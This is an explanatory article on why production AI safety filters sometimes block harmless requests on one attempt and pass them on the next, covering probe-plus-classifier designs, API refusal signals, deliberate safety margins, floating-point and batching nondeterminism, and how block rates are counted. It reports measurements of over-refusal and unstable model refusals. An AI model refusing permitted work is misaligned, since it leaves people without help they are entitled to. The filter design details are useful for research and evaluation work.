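# Measuring rare, nondeterministic false blocks in production AI safety filters

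## What a false block is and how it reaches the user

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use automated safety filters. A safety filter is a set of classifiers. These are AI systems, usually much smaller than the main model, that score a conversation for signs of prohibited use, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into someone else's network. If the score passes a set limit, the filter intervenes. Any such intervention is a block, whether the filter refuses the request, returns an error, cuts the answer off partway or passes the question to a different model.

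A false block occurs when a safety filter blocks a request that the provider's written policy allows. For example, a programmer might ask for help with a crash and get a notice about cyberattacks. Some false blocks recur every time the user tries the request. Others disappear on the next attempt, which makes them hard to study because whoever investigates the complaint may well see the request go through.

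### What the filter inspects

A filter scores more than the message the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can set off a block. Applications built on a model also add a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and descriptions of the tools the model may call. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, advises checking both for the wording behind certain refusals. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that run on the model's answer as well as the prompt. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send quite different requests, and "the same request" has to mean the same full context.

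Running a strong classifier over all of this text takes a lot of compute, so some providers screen in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The cheap first stage is a linear probe. As the main model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it produces a long list of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up into a single score, which costs almost nothing because the model has computed the numbers anyway. A running average over recent tokens keeps one odd word from raising the alarm. If the averaged score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained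 for this job, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In an invented example where the limit for a block is 0, a probe score of 1.0 and a classifier score of −1.5 give 0.55 − 0.675 = −0.125, and the exchange passes. With a classifier score of −1.2, the total would be +0.01, a block. A slight shift anywhere in the calculation can push a request this close to the limit to the other side. The check also runs continuously while the model writes, and a single flag stops everything after it, so a long answer has many chances to be blocked.

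In a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on it, the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, including harmful ones. Out of 100,000 queries, about 5,500 were checked again and about 50 would have been blocked, so more than 99% of first-stage alarms would never have reached a user. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this arrangement to passing a customer on to a manager. The first stage can be highly sensitive because its alarms add computing time rather than cause refusals.

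Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two tiers, though its first tier only sorts content by topic, such as whether it relates to biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 5 uses the probe-then-classifier layout for cybersecurity.

Some safety checks flag a conversation without blocking the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a check in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and assigns it a priority for human review. Because the user already has the answer by then, the check's reported 1% false-positive rate does not measure how often harmless users get blocked.

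### What the user or developer sees

When a Claude model blocks a request made through Anthropic's API, the developer receives a normal response with HTTP status 200, which signals success, and a `stop_reason` field set to `refusal`. A second field gives the policy category, though it can be empty. Anthropic lists five categories: `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (help with building competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` (attempts to copy out the model's internal reasoning) and `general_harms`. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that benign or beneficial work can trigger any of these except `reasoning_extraction`. The refusal may arrive before any output or partway through an answer, in which case the developer should discard the partial output. Ordinary error monitoring misses these blocks because of the success status, so a team that wants to count them has to log them as a separate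 event.

Developers can also ask for a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers the blocked request. The response then identifies that model and marks the switch. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, show a notice, and label the reply. If a user turns switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

Counting answers from the fallback model can overstate the number of blocks. After one block in an API conversation with fallbacks enabled, Anthropic's system sends later turns to the weaker fallback model for about an hour without trying the original first. Ten fallback answers may therefore come from a single block. The later turns carry no handover mark, because no model declined them.

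Other providers signal blocks differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* documents an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Google's *Safety settings* describes an HTTP 400 error (a rejected request) that includes a reason. Microsoft returns an error when it blocks a prompt, but a success code when it filters an answer.

| Provider | Block before any output | Block during the answer |
|---|---|---|
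| Anthropic | HTTP 200, `stop_reason` is `refusal`, no content | Same code after partial output |
| OpenAI (cybersecurity) | Error, code `cyber_policy` | Same error among the streamed events |
| Google | HTTP 400, code `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist` | Error event in the stream |
| Microsoft | HTTP 400, code `content_filter` | HTTP 200, `finish_reason` is `content_filter` |

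For most organisations, the `cyber_policy` error in the OpenAI row appears after suspicious activity across their traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has suspended their access to the model. An ordinary request can therefore fail because of what the same account sent earlier. OpenAI also checks individual requests, but only for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it does not keep their data. In ChatGPT, the user may at first notice only a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that ChatGPT may hold a response while a further check runs, then either deliver it or withhold the content.

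Microsoft's guide also documents the opposite failure, in which a request goes through unfiltered because the filter is down or too slow. The response then includes an error message. Counting it as a pass would be a mistake, because the filter returned no verdict.

Some interventions produce no code. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with one restriction that weakened the model's answers on an estimated 0.03% of traffic, with no notice to the user. Counting refusals and fallbacks would not have detected it.

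### Correct blocks, the safety margin and errors

Three people can get a refusal with the same category code, `cyber`, for different reasons. The first asked for ransomware, and the block was correct. The second asked to list the services on a publicly accessible server, which is probably harmless, but the provider chose to block such requests because they resemble an attacker's first steps. The third asked for a cake recipe, and the filter blocked it by mistake.

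Anthropic calls the middle case the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are likely benign, so that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and the margin makes it less likely that such an error lets that content through. It also makes jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a filter, less effective, because a small breach only lets through requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

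Identifying which requests lie in the margin requires a written policy. Anthropic published one for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, with four categories. Anthropic intends to block all prohibited uses, such as malware development, and for now also "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing. Many requests in "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, should pass, but the filter still blocks a large fraction of them. This category overlaps heavily with the margin. The classifiers "are not intended to block" benign uses, such as debugging and log analysis.

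The distinction between margin and error is less clear than the three examples suggest. Anthropic describes blocks of benign uses as likely false positives "as part of the safety margin". A blocked debugging request is therefore a false block, because the written policy allows the request, but it also results from a threshold that the company set on purpose. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given debugging request was blocked because the threshold is wide or because the classifier misread the request.

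False blocks also become more or less common as a provider changes its safety margin. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. In cybersecurity, Anthropic first widened the margin with a classifier, added at the end of June, that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer safeguards later produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which did not require a better classifier.

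Google leaves a similar choice to its customers. Developers can set the adjustable Gemini filters to block content with a high, medium or even low probability of being unsafe. Developers who choose the low threshold are choosing a wide margin.

### Block probability and block rate

The block probability of a request is the chance that the filter blocks that particular request, with its full context, on a given attempt. The block rate is the average of these probabilities over a stated population. For $N$ requests with block probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

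$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

A persistent block has a probability near 1, so it recurs on nearly every attempt. Xinyu He (2026), a Microsoft employee, described what looks like one on the company's question forum. A deployed model that had worked fine suddenly refused everything, even "hi". It remained unclear whether a filter was responsible. An intermittent block occurs on only some attempts. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a program requests several answers to one prompt, and the sample response shows one answer that passed and another that the filter stopped.

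The block rate alone does not show which kind of block produced it. If we assume for simplicity that all requests are harmless, a rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, could mean that one request in 2,000 is always blocked and the rest never are (a concentrated world), or that every request has a 0.0005 chance of being blocked (a scattered world). A million different requests, sent once each, would produce about 500 blocks in either world. Sending more requests once each would not help distinguish the two, because a randomly chosen request has the same 0.0005 chance of being blocked in both.

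Sending the 500 blocked requests again reveals the difference. In the concentrated world the filter blocks all 500, and in the scattered world the expected number is 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25, so most likely none. Users would notice the difference too. If 2,000 companies each ran their own fixed request once a day, then in the concentrated world, on average, one of them would be blocked every day of the year and the others never. In the scattered world, each company would have a chance of 1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵, or about 17%, of at least one block during the year, and hardly any would see two.

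Concentrated and scattered blocks need different fixes. Concentrated blocks come from a stable misjudgement about certain content, so the provider has to change the rules, the training data or the threshold. For biology, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses and then retrained the classifier. Resending the same request won't help the user, but rewording it or using another model might. When blocks are scattered, the 500 blocked requests have nothing in common, so retraining the classifier on them would teach it nothing useful. The provider can instead remove the source of the variation or require a second, independent check before any block. Two independent checks would both fire on a harmless request with probability 0.0005², or once in four million attempts. Requiring both would also let more harmful requests through. If each check catches a harmful request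 99% of the time, the two together catch about 98%. With concentrated blocks, the second check would repeat the first one's mistake.

Anthropic leans towards the view that false blocks by its own filters are concentrated in particular requests. It tells developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model "usually earns another refusal". However, it gives no figure, and the advice covers correct blocks, which should recur, as well as false ones.

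A real filter can easily produce a mixture of persistent and intermittent blocks. Suppose that among a million harmless requests, 400 have a block probability of 1, another 1,000 have a probability of 0.1, and the rest have a probability of 0. The expected number of blocks is 400 + 100 = 500, which is again 0.05% of requests. Intermittent blocks make up a fifth of that total, but the number of requests exposed to them is 2.5 times the number that are always blocked.

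## Why the same request can be blocked once and pass the next time

The same request can be blocked once and pass the next time only if something else changes between the attempts. The model may write a different answer, or a filter that samples its verdict may return a different one. Rounding errors vary with server load. A retry may also run on another machine or software version, or the provider may have adjusted the filter.

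Which sources of variation matter depends on the filter's design. An input classifier scores the request without drawing random numbers, so only rounding, routing and adjustments can change the score. An output classifier has one more source of variation, because the answer it scores can differ on every attempt.

| What changes | Input classifier that returns a score | Output classifier that returns a score | Filter that writes its verdict |
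|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sampled answer | No effect | Reads a different text | Reads a different text, if it checks answers |
| The sampled verdict | No effect | No effect | Can change the verdict directly |
| Rounding errors from batch size | Shift the score slightly | Shift the score and can change the answer it reads | Can change a word of the verdict |
| Hardware or software version | Shifts the score, usually slightly | Same, and can change the answer it reads | Can change a word of the verdict |
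| The provider's settings | Move the threshold or the scores | Move the threshold or the scores | Change the instructions or the model |

### Sampling of the model's answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With logits $\ell_i$ and a setting called the temperature, $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

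$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The server then draws a token at random from these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates them on the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the server always picks that token. At any higher temperature, two attempts usually produce different answers.

An output filter with no randomness of its own can pass one attempt and block the next because the model's answer can vary between attempts. Suppose a programmer asks why a login form crashes. In 49 answers out of 50, the model only fixes the bug, and in one it also demonstrates an attack on the form. If the filter always blocks the answer with the attack and never blocks the others, the request has a block probability of 2%.

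Sampling can also affect an input classifier once a conversation has more than one turn. The second turn's input includes the model's first answer, which can vary between runs, so a user who retypes the same messages may give the classifier different text.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much sampling changes a model's own refusals. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 attempts. Over just the five attempts at temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%, and over the five at temperature 0 it was still 4.9% to 12.0%.

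These percentages count prompts that changed at least once, so they grow with the number of attempts, and a flip rate from 20 attempts is not comparable with one from two. If a model refuses a prompt with probability $p$ and otherwise complies, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, a formula that *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) applies to AI judges. For $p = 0.95$, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 9.5% over two attempts and $1 - 0.95^{20} - 0.05^{20}$, or about 64%, over 20.

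Some of the flips came from the labelling. At temperature 0, 81 prompts changed label for Qwen 2.5, but in nine of those cases all five responses were byte-identical, so the change came from the judge. The average flip rate also depends on the choice of labels, falling from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial answers are counted as refusals.

In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the instability was concentrated where the rules are unclear. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, no single label appeared in at least 16 of 20 attempts. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable.

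### Filters that sample their verdict

Some filters are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. If the server samples the output tokens, the same text can receive different verdicts. Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids this by combining two numerical scores.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove the variation, because a reasoning model may still sample its internal reasoning before it answers. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports that five runs of an identical request to Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by up to 7 percentage points in accuracy. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16% to 37% of 43 video clips changed label across repeated runs, depending on the set-up. A safety filter may well be more consistent, because judging autism from home video is much harder than spotting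 a request for malware.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) found much more stable decisions in a content moderation experiment. It ran 100 cases, half of them chosen because they had flipped in an earlier evaluation, through Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 1,000 times each. At temperature 0.1, the model approved 84 cases every time and removed the other 16 every time, although its reasoning varied noticeably in half of the 100 cases.

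*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of filters from 17 developers, provides the most direct evidence on safety filters. The researchers ran the content moderation test five times for 45 combinations of filter and test set, mostly at temperature 0. The standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. The share of harmful prompts detected did not measurably vary for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised classifier, but varied by about 0.6 points either way for GPT-5.2, a general model run at its provider's default sampling setting.

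That is reassuring about clear cases, but the test prompts deliberately excluded borderline content, where variation is most likely. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual verdicts change, because a new mistake on one prompt can cancel a correction on another. One model in the benchmark, gpt-oss-20b, failed to return a usable verdict on 260 of 1,400 prompts in one run and 299 in another, with identical settings at temperature 0.

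### Floating-point arithmetic and batch size

Rounding can make results vary even at temperature 0, when the server draws nothing at random. Computers store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The hardware rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in random orders and gets 102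 different totals.

The order changes from one attempt to the next because servers process requests in groups:

1. To use a graphics processor (GPU) efficiently, the server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and computes them together.
2. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts at the end.
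3. The additions for a given request therefore happen in a different order, and the last digits of the results differ.
4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the user can neither see nor control.

No information leaks between requests in this process. If the server received the same batch again, it would compute exactly the same numbers.

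Thinking Machines Lab rejects a common alternative explanation, that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this way, but the calculations that generate text rarely use such operations, and repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same bits every time. On an idle server, ten retries of a blocked request may all go through identical arithmetic, so their agreement would be little evidence of what happens at a busy hour.

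Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on a large model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with answers of 1,000 tokens, and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions. All 1,000 answers were identical when the lab used batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly but keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size.

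Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS). They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer counts for more than 3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

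In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and that lead of 0.01 percentage points was enough to change the rest of the answer.

An output filter may therefore receive different texts for the same request, even when the main model runs at temperature 0. Rounding also affects the classifier, which is a neural network too, so its score for the same text can shift slightly from batch to batch.

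### Why intermittent blocks gather at the threshold

A slightly different score changes the outcome only if it crosses the threshold. Let $s$ be a request's average score, $t$ the threshold for a block and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the block probability is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{s - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a threshold of 0.500 and noise of 0.001, a request that scores 0.499 sits one standard deviation below the line, and the filter blocks it about 16% of the time. A request at 0.490 sits ten standard deviations below, and the filter practically never blocks it.

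| Average score | Block probability |
|---|---|
| 0.490 | Practically 0 |
| 0.497 | 0.1% |
| 0.498 | 2.3% |
| 0.499 | 16% |
| 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.501 | 84% |
| 0.503 | 99.9% |
| 0.510 | Practically 100% |

Only requests that score very close to the threshold are blocked intermittently. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million harmless requests have scores spread evenly between 0.450 and 0.550, and that the rest score far lower. The filter blocks about 500, or 0.05%. Only about 47 requests, those within about 0.0023 of the threshold, have a block probability between 1% and 99%. If someone sent the 500 blocked requests again, with fresh noise, about 6 would pass. With ten times as much noise, about 465 requests would have a block probability in that range, and about 56 of the 500 blocked requests would pass the second time. The total number of blocks would barely change, because noise pushes about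 as many scores below the threshold as above it.

The amount of noise in production classifiers is not public, but measurements on a small open model suggest its scale. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how much the gap between the two highest logits changed when Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. The standard deviation of the change was 0.084 in bfloat16, 0.0105 in float16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and 0.000012 in 32-bit arithmetic.

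If a classifier converts such a gap into a probability with the usual logistic function, a small shift in the gap moves a probability near 0.5 by a quarter as much. That gives noise of roughly 0.021, 0.0026 and 0.000003, so the 0.001 in the example lies between the values for the two more precise formats. In bfloat16, the bell-curve formula would give the request scoring 0.490 about a 32% chance of being blocked, instead of practically zero. So whether a request counts as "close to the threshold" depends on the number format as well as on its score.

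The same experiments support the idea that changes happen mostly at close calls. In a float16 test of 32,640 steps, batching changed the leading token 62 times. All 62 changes occurred at steps where the original gap was below 0.05, and only 4.3% of steps had gaps that small.

The bell curve is a simplification. About half of the measured shifts in the 16-bit formats were exactly zero, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics. The arithmetic seems to follow one of a few fixed paths, each with its own rounding error. A request might score 0.4995 on one path and 0.5005 on another, which the server uses 30% of the time. Its long-run block probability is then 30%, but two attempts a second apart will probably take the same path and give the same result. Retries made close together are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread over a day.

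### How often batching changes a decision

Classifiers that choose from a fixed list of options are the closest public substitute for a filter that returns a score. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two such models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,400 decisions. Processing requests in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed at least one digit of the output for more than 90% of the decisions, but it changed the chosen option for only 8 decisions (0.33%) in the smaller model and 15 (0.62%) in the larger.

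These rates do not carry over to a safety filter. The tasks included sorting customer messages into 77 categories, where close calls are common, while most ordinary chatbot requests probably score far below the blocking threshold.

Rounding errors have more chances to change a long answer. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 3,380 benchmark questions at temperature 0. Reordering the questions alone changed whether the answer was right for 1.72% of them. Common ways of speeding up a server, such as reusing earlier work on a shared opening text or processing a long prompt in pieces, had no larger an effect. All of these changes disappeared with batch-invariant kernels. Without those kernels, 70% of the changes in correctness caused by the speed-up features were in the tenth of questions where the model's word choices were least certain. Answer length predicted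 these changes almost as well, but length and uncertainty are hard to separate because long answers contain more uncertain words.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked whether batching changes refusals. Each of the paper's four studies keeps the prompt and model fixed, sets the temperature to 0, and compares results under different serving conditions. The first study covered 31,410 scored responses from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using batches of up to 32. It used safety prompts and, as a control, questions about knowledge and reasoning. The label assigned by automated scoring changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of control questions.

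A reviewer read 63 of the apparent flips and judged 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The other 46 (73%) were scoring artefacts, such as differently worded refusals that the scoring program had misclassified. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600. This rate depends on the judgement of a single reviewer, who could also have made mistakes.

An extension to 15 models and 127,224 records found flip rates between 0.00% and 2.39%, and safety prompts were no more likely to flip than control questions. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to change their refusals more, with a correlation of 0.91. These figures come from automated scoring without the manual correction, so artefacts may inflate them too.

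Kadadekar also tested whether the outcome depends on which other requests share the batch, and found no overall effect in 14,250 records. The test could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected flip rate, so it cannot rule out effects as small as that rate.

The strongest evidence that batching was the cause comes from 55 prompts whose labels had already changed once. Of these, 22 flipped again with ordinary kernels, and none flipped with batch-invariant kernels. The other 33 did not flip in either condition, so a single new comparison failed to reproduce most of the known label changes.

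Kadadekar's work and Larsen's seed-and-temperature study both examine how small models themselves refuse, mainly on prompts where refusal is the right response. Neither puts a separate safety filter around the model or measures false blocks in production. Measuring the rate of false blocks would require sending harmless requests through the provider's own classifier under the load of real traffic. The two studies do show that a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on another, and that automated scoring can make such changes look several times more common than they are.

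### Different machines, versions and account states

A large service runs many copies of its software, often on several kinds of GPU, and a retry may reach a different copy. Each GPU type has its own kernels and internal rounding. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications on three NVIDIA GPU models in 32-bit arithmetic. With NVIDIA's standard software, none of the seven gave identical bits on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output, far smaller than bfloat16 rounding errors. On their own, they would change the outcome only for a request whose score was almost exactly at the threshold.

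Two copies of the same classifier can make different decisions even on identical hardware. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the same server with the same settings, between 0 and 22 of the 2,400 decisions changed (up to 0.92%), depending on the software and number format. Compressing the models to 4-bit numbers to save memory changed far more, between 3.5% and 5.8% of decisions. A provider that served a compressed classifier on some machines and the original on others would therefore block some requests intermittently, depending on which machine handled them.

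Sometimes the request itself has changed without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the new date changed the results for up to 37.6% of prompts, a difference that looked like a hardware effect. A support engineer who replays yesterday's blocked request through such a template therefore sends a different prompt from the one that was blocked.

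Whether a request is blocked can also depend on the state of the conversation, the account or the service. Anthropic's hour-long switch to a fallback model, OpenAI's suspensions and Microsoft's filter outages can each cause the same request to be blocked on one attempt and answered on the next, even if there is no noise in the classifier's score.

### Silent changes to the filter

Providers also change their filters over time, sometimes without an announcement. In the threshold model, such a change moves $t$ or shifts the scores. If the provider raises the threshold from 0.500 to 0.505, the block probability for a request that scores 0.502, again with noise of 0.001, falls from about 98% to about 0.1%. A user whose request is blocked on Monday and passes on Friday may take the block for a random glitch.

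Waibl and colleagues found a probable case when they compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, had gone from flagging 16.0% of harmless prompts to 20.3%, or from 48 to about 61 of the 300 in their set. They think a vendor update is the most likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier run used different test and scoring settings, which explained most of the large changes in other filters. They also found unexplained drops in detection by two OpenAI models and warn that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack".

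An update produces a lasting change that affects many similar requests at once, while noise moves individual requests back and forth across the threshold. Two attempts a week apart are not enough to distinguish the two. Sending a fixed set of requests every day could be, since an update would shift the results from a particular date onward.

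## What to count, and how to decide that a block was false

A usable false-block rate needs a stated unit and a stated rule for calling a block false. Two people can count the blocks in the same log and publish rates that differ by a factor of 20 because one divides by requests and the other by sessions. They can also disagree about which blocks to include, since some of the requests were harmful and rightly blocked.

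### Requests, sessions, users and tasks

A request is one call to the model. A session is a conversation or a stretch of continuous work, usually with many requests. A task is a piece of work with a result, such as fixing a bug, and an AI agent may send hundreds of requests to complete one without anyone typing. Some reports instead give the share of users who were blocked at least once in a given period.

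If every request has the same block probability $p$ and the outcomes are independent, the chance $S$ of at least one block in $n$ requests is

$$S = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the filter blocks 0.05% of requests, a session of 100 requests has a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of at least one block. The table's request counts are invented, but the filter is the same in every row.

| Unit | Requests | Chance of at least one block |
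|---|---|---|
| Single request | 1 | 0.05% |
| Short chat | 10 | 0.5% |
| Working session | 100 | 4.9% |
| Long agent task | 400 | 18% |
| Regular user's month | 2,000 | 63% |

A provider could accurately report that it blocks one request in 2,000 even though most of its regular users are blocked at least once a month. A per-user figure needs a time period, because at that rate a user who sends 100 requests in a day would have only a 4.9% chance of being blocked that day.

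### Why blocks come in clusters

The formula fails when one block makes another more likely, which is common in conversations. Each new turn sends the earlier turns to the model again, so a phrase that set off the filter once is still there the next time.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 sessions of 20 turns each. In ten of them, something in turn 6 sets off the filter, and it does so again on every later turn. That makes 15 blocks in each of the ten sessions, or 150 in 20,000 requests, a rate of 0.75%. The formula would turn this rate into a 14% chance of a block per session, but only 1% of the sessions have one.

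Anthropic's "sticky routing", which sends later turns straight to the fallback model, also changes the count. In the example, only the first of each 15 blocks would occur. Anthropic says it does this because developers could otherwise keep paying for refusals that were bound to recur.

| Count | Without sticky routing | With sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 150 | 10 |
| Requests tried on the first model | 20,000 | 19,860 |
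| Blocks per request tried | 0.75% | 0.05% |
| Turns that the first model did not answer | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Sessions with a block | 1% | 1% |

The filter is equally strict in both columns, and the same ten people lose the model they asked for, but the rate per request differs by a factor of 15. Someone comparing such rates from before and after a provider introduced sticky routing, for example, might wrongly conclude that the filter had improved.

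The user's habits also affect the count. Anthropic keeps the routing decision for about an hour, which it describes as best-effort, so someone who returns to a conversation after a longer break may trigger a second block. In Anthropic's apps, however, the model picker stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research.

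A developer can separate these cases with the `usage.iterations` field, which lists every attempt behind a response. If a request is blocked and then falls back, the field contains a `message` entry for the model that declined and a `fallback_message` entry for the one that answered. It contains only the `fallback_message` entry if sticky routing sent the turn straight to the fallback model. Searching for the stop reason `refusal` would miss both cases, because a successful fallback ends with a stop reason such as `end_turn`.

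Automatic retries also distort the count. A developer can name up to three fallback models, and if the original model and all three fallbacks decline, one user action produces four refusals. A program that resends a request to the same model up to three times also logs four blocks if the block persists. If the block is intermittent, the program may log one block and then deliver an answer, and the user notices only a short delay. It is best to count only first attempts when measuring how often the filter errs, and final outcomes when measuring what users experience.

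Final outcomes also depend on how busy the service is. When the fallback model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic's API skips it and returns the original refusal. Visible refusals can therefore increase on a busy day even if the filter blocks the same number of requests.

Blocks can also cluster by account. Mike Famulare, a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Fable 5 fell back on the first turn of "essentially every session on my account". In one of those sessions, the only user input was "hello!" (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). If one account in a thousand were affected like this, the average block rate across all sessions would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, but those users could hardly use the model.

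Clustering makes an exact conversion impossible, but we can still bound the session rate. If sessions have $n$ requests and the average block rate is $p$, the share of sessions with a block lies between $p$ and $np$. It equals $p$ if all the blocks fall in a few sessions where every request is blocked, and $np$ if no session has more than one block. For 100 requests at 0.05%, the share is between 0.05% and 5%. The formula's 4.9% is close to the upper bound because independent blocks rarely fall in the same session.

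### The launch figures for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with safeguards that "trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions". It also reported that, in early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The announcement does not give the length of a session, so nobody outside the company can convert the figure into a rate per request. If the share was exactly 5% and each session had 100 requests, the rate per request was between 0.05% and 5%. With 10 requests per session, it was at least 0.5%.

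The two versions of the figure may measure slightly different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that a block in the API leads to a fallback only if the developer has set one up. A session that ended in an API refusal therefore had a trigger but no fallback. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted such sessions as free of fallbacks.

Both versions cover correct blocks as well as false ones. Claburn asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals, got no immediate answer, and concluded that the false-positive rate could be above or below 5%. The share of all sessions with a false block cannot exceed the trigger rate, because every session with a false block also counts towards the trigger rate. The false-positive rate could be higher than the trigger rate among requests in a particular field, or for a particular group of users.

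Press coverage also included a much smaller figure. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* reports that about 0.05% of queries trigger the fallback, and attributes the figure to Anthropic via a Fast Company article. The figure does not appear in Anthropic's launch announcement, which gives only the session figures, or in the system card, which describes the new safeguards without estimating how much traffic they affect.

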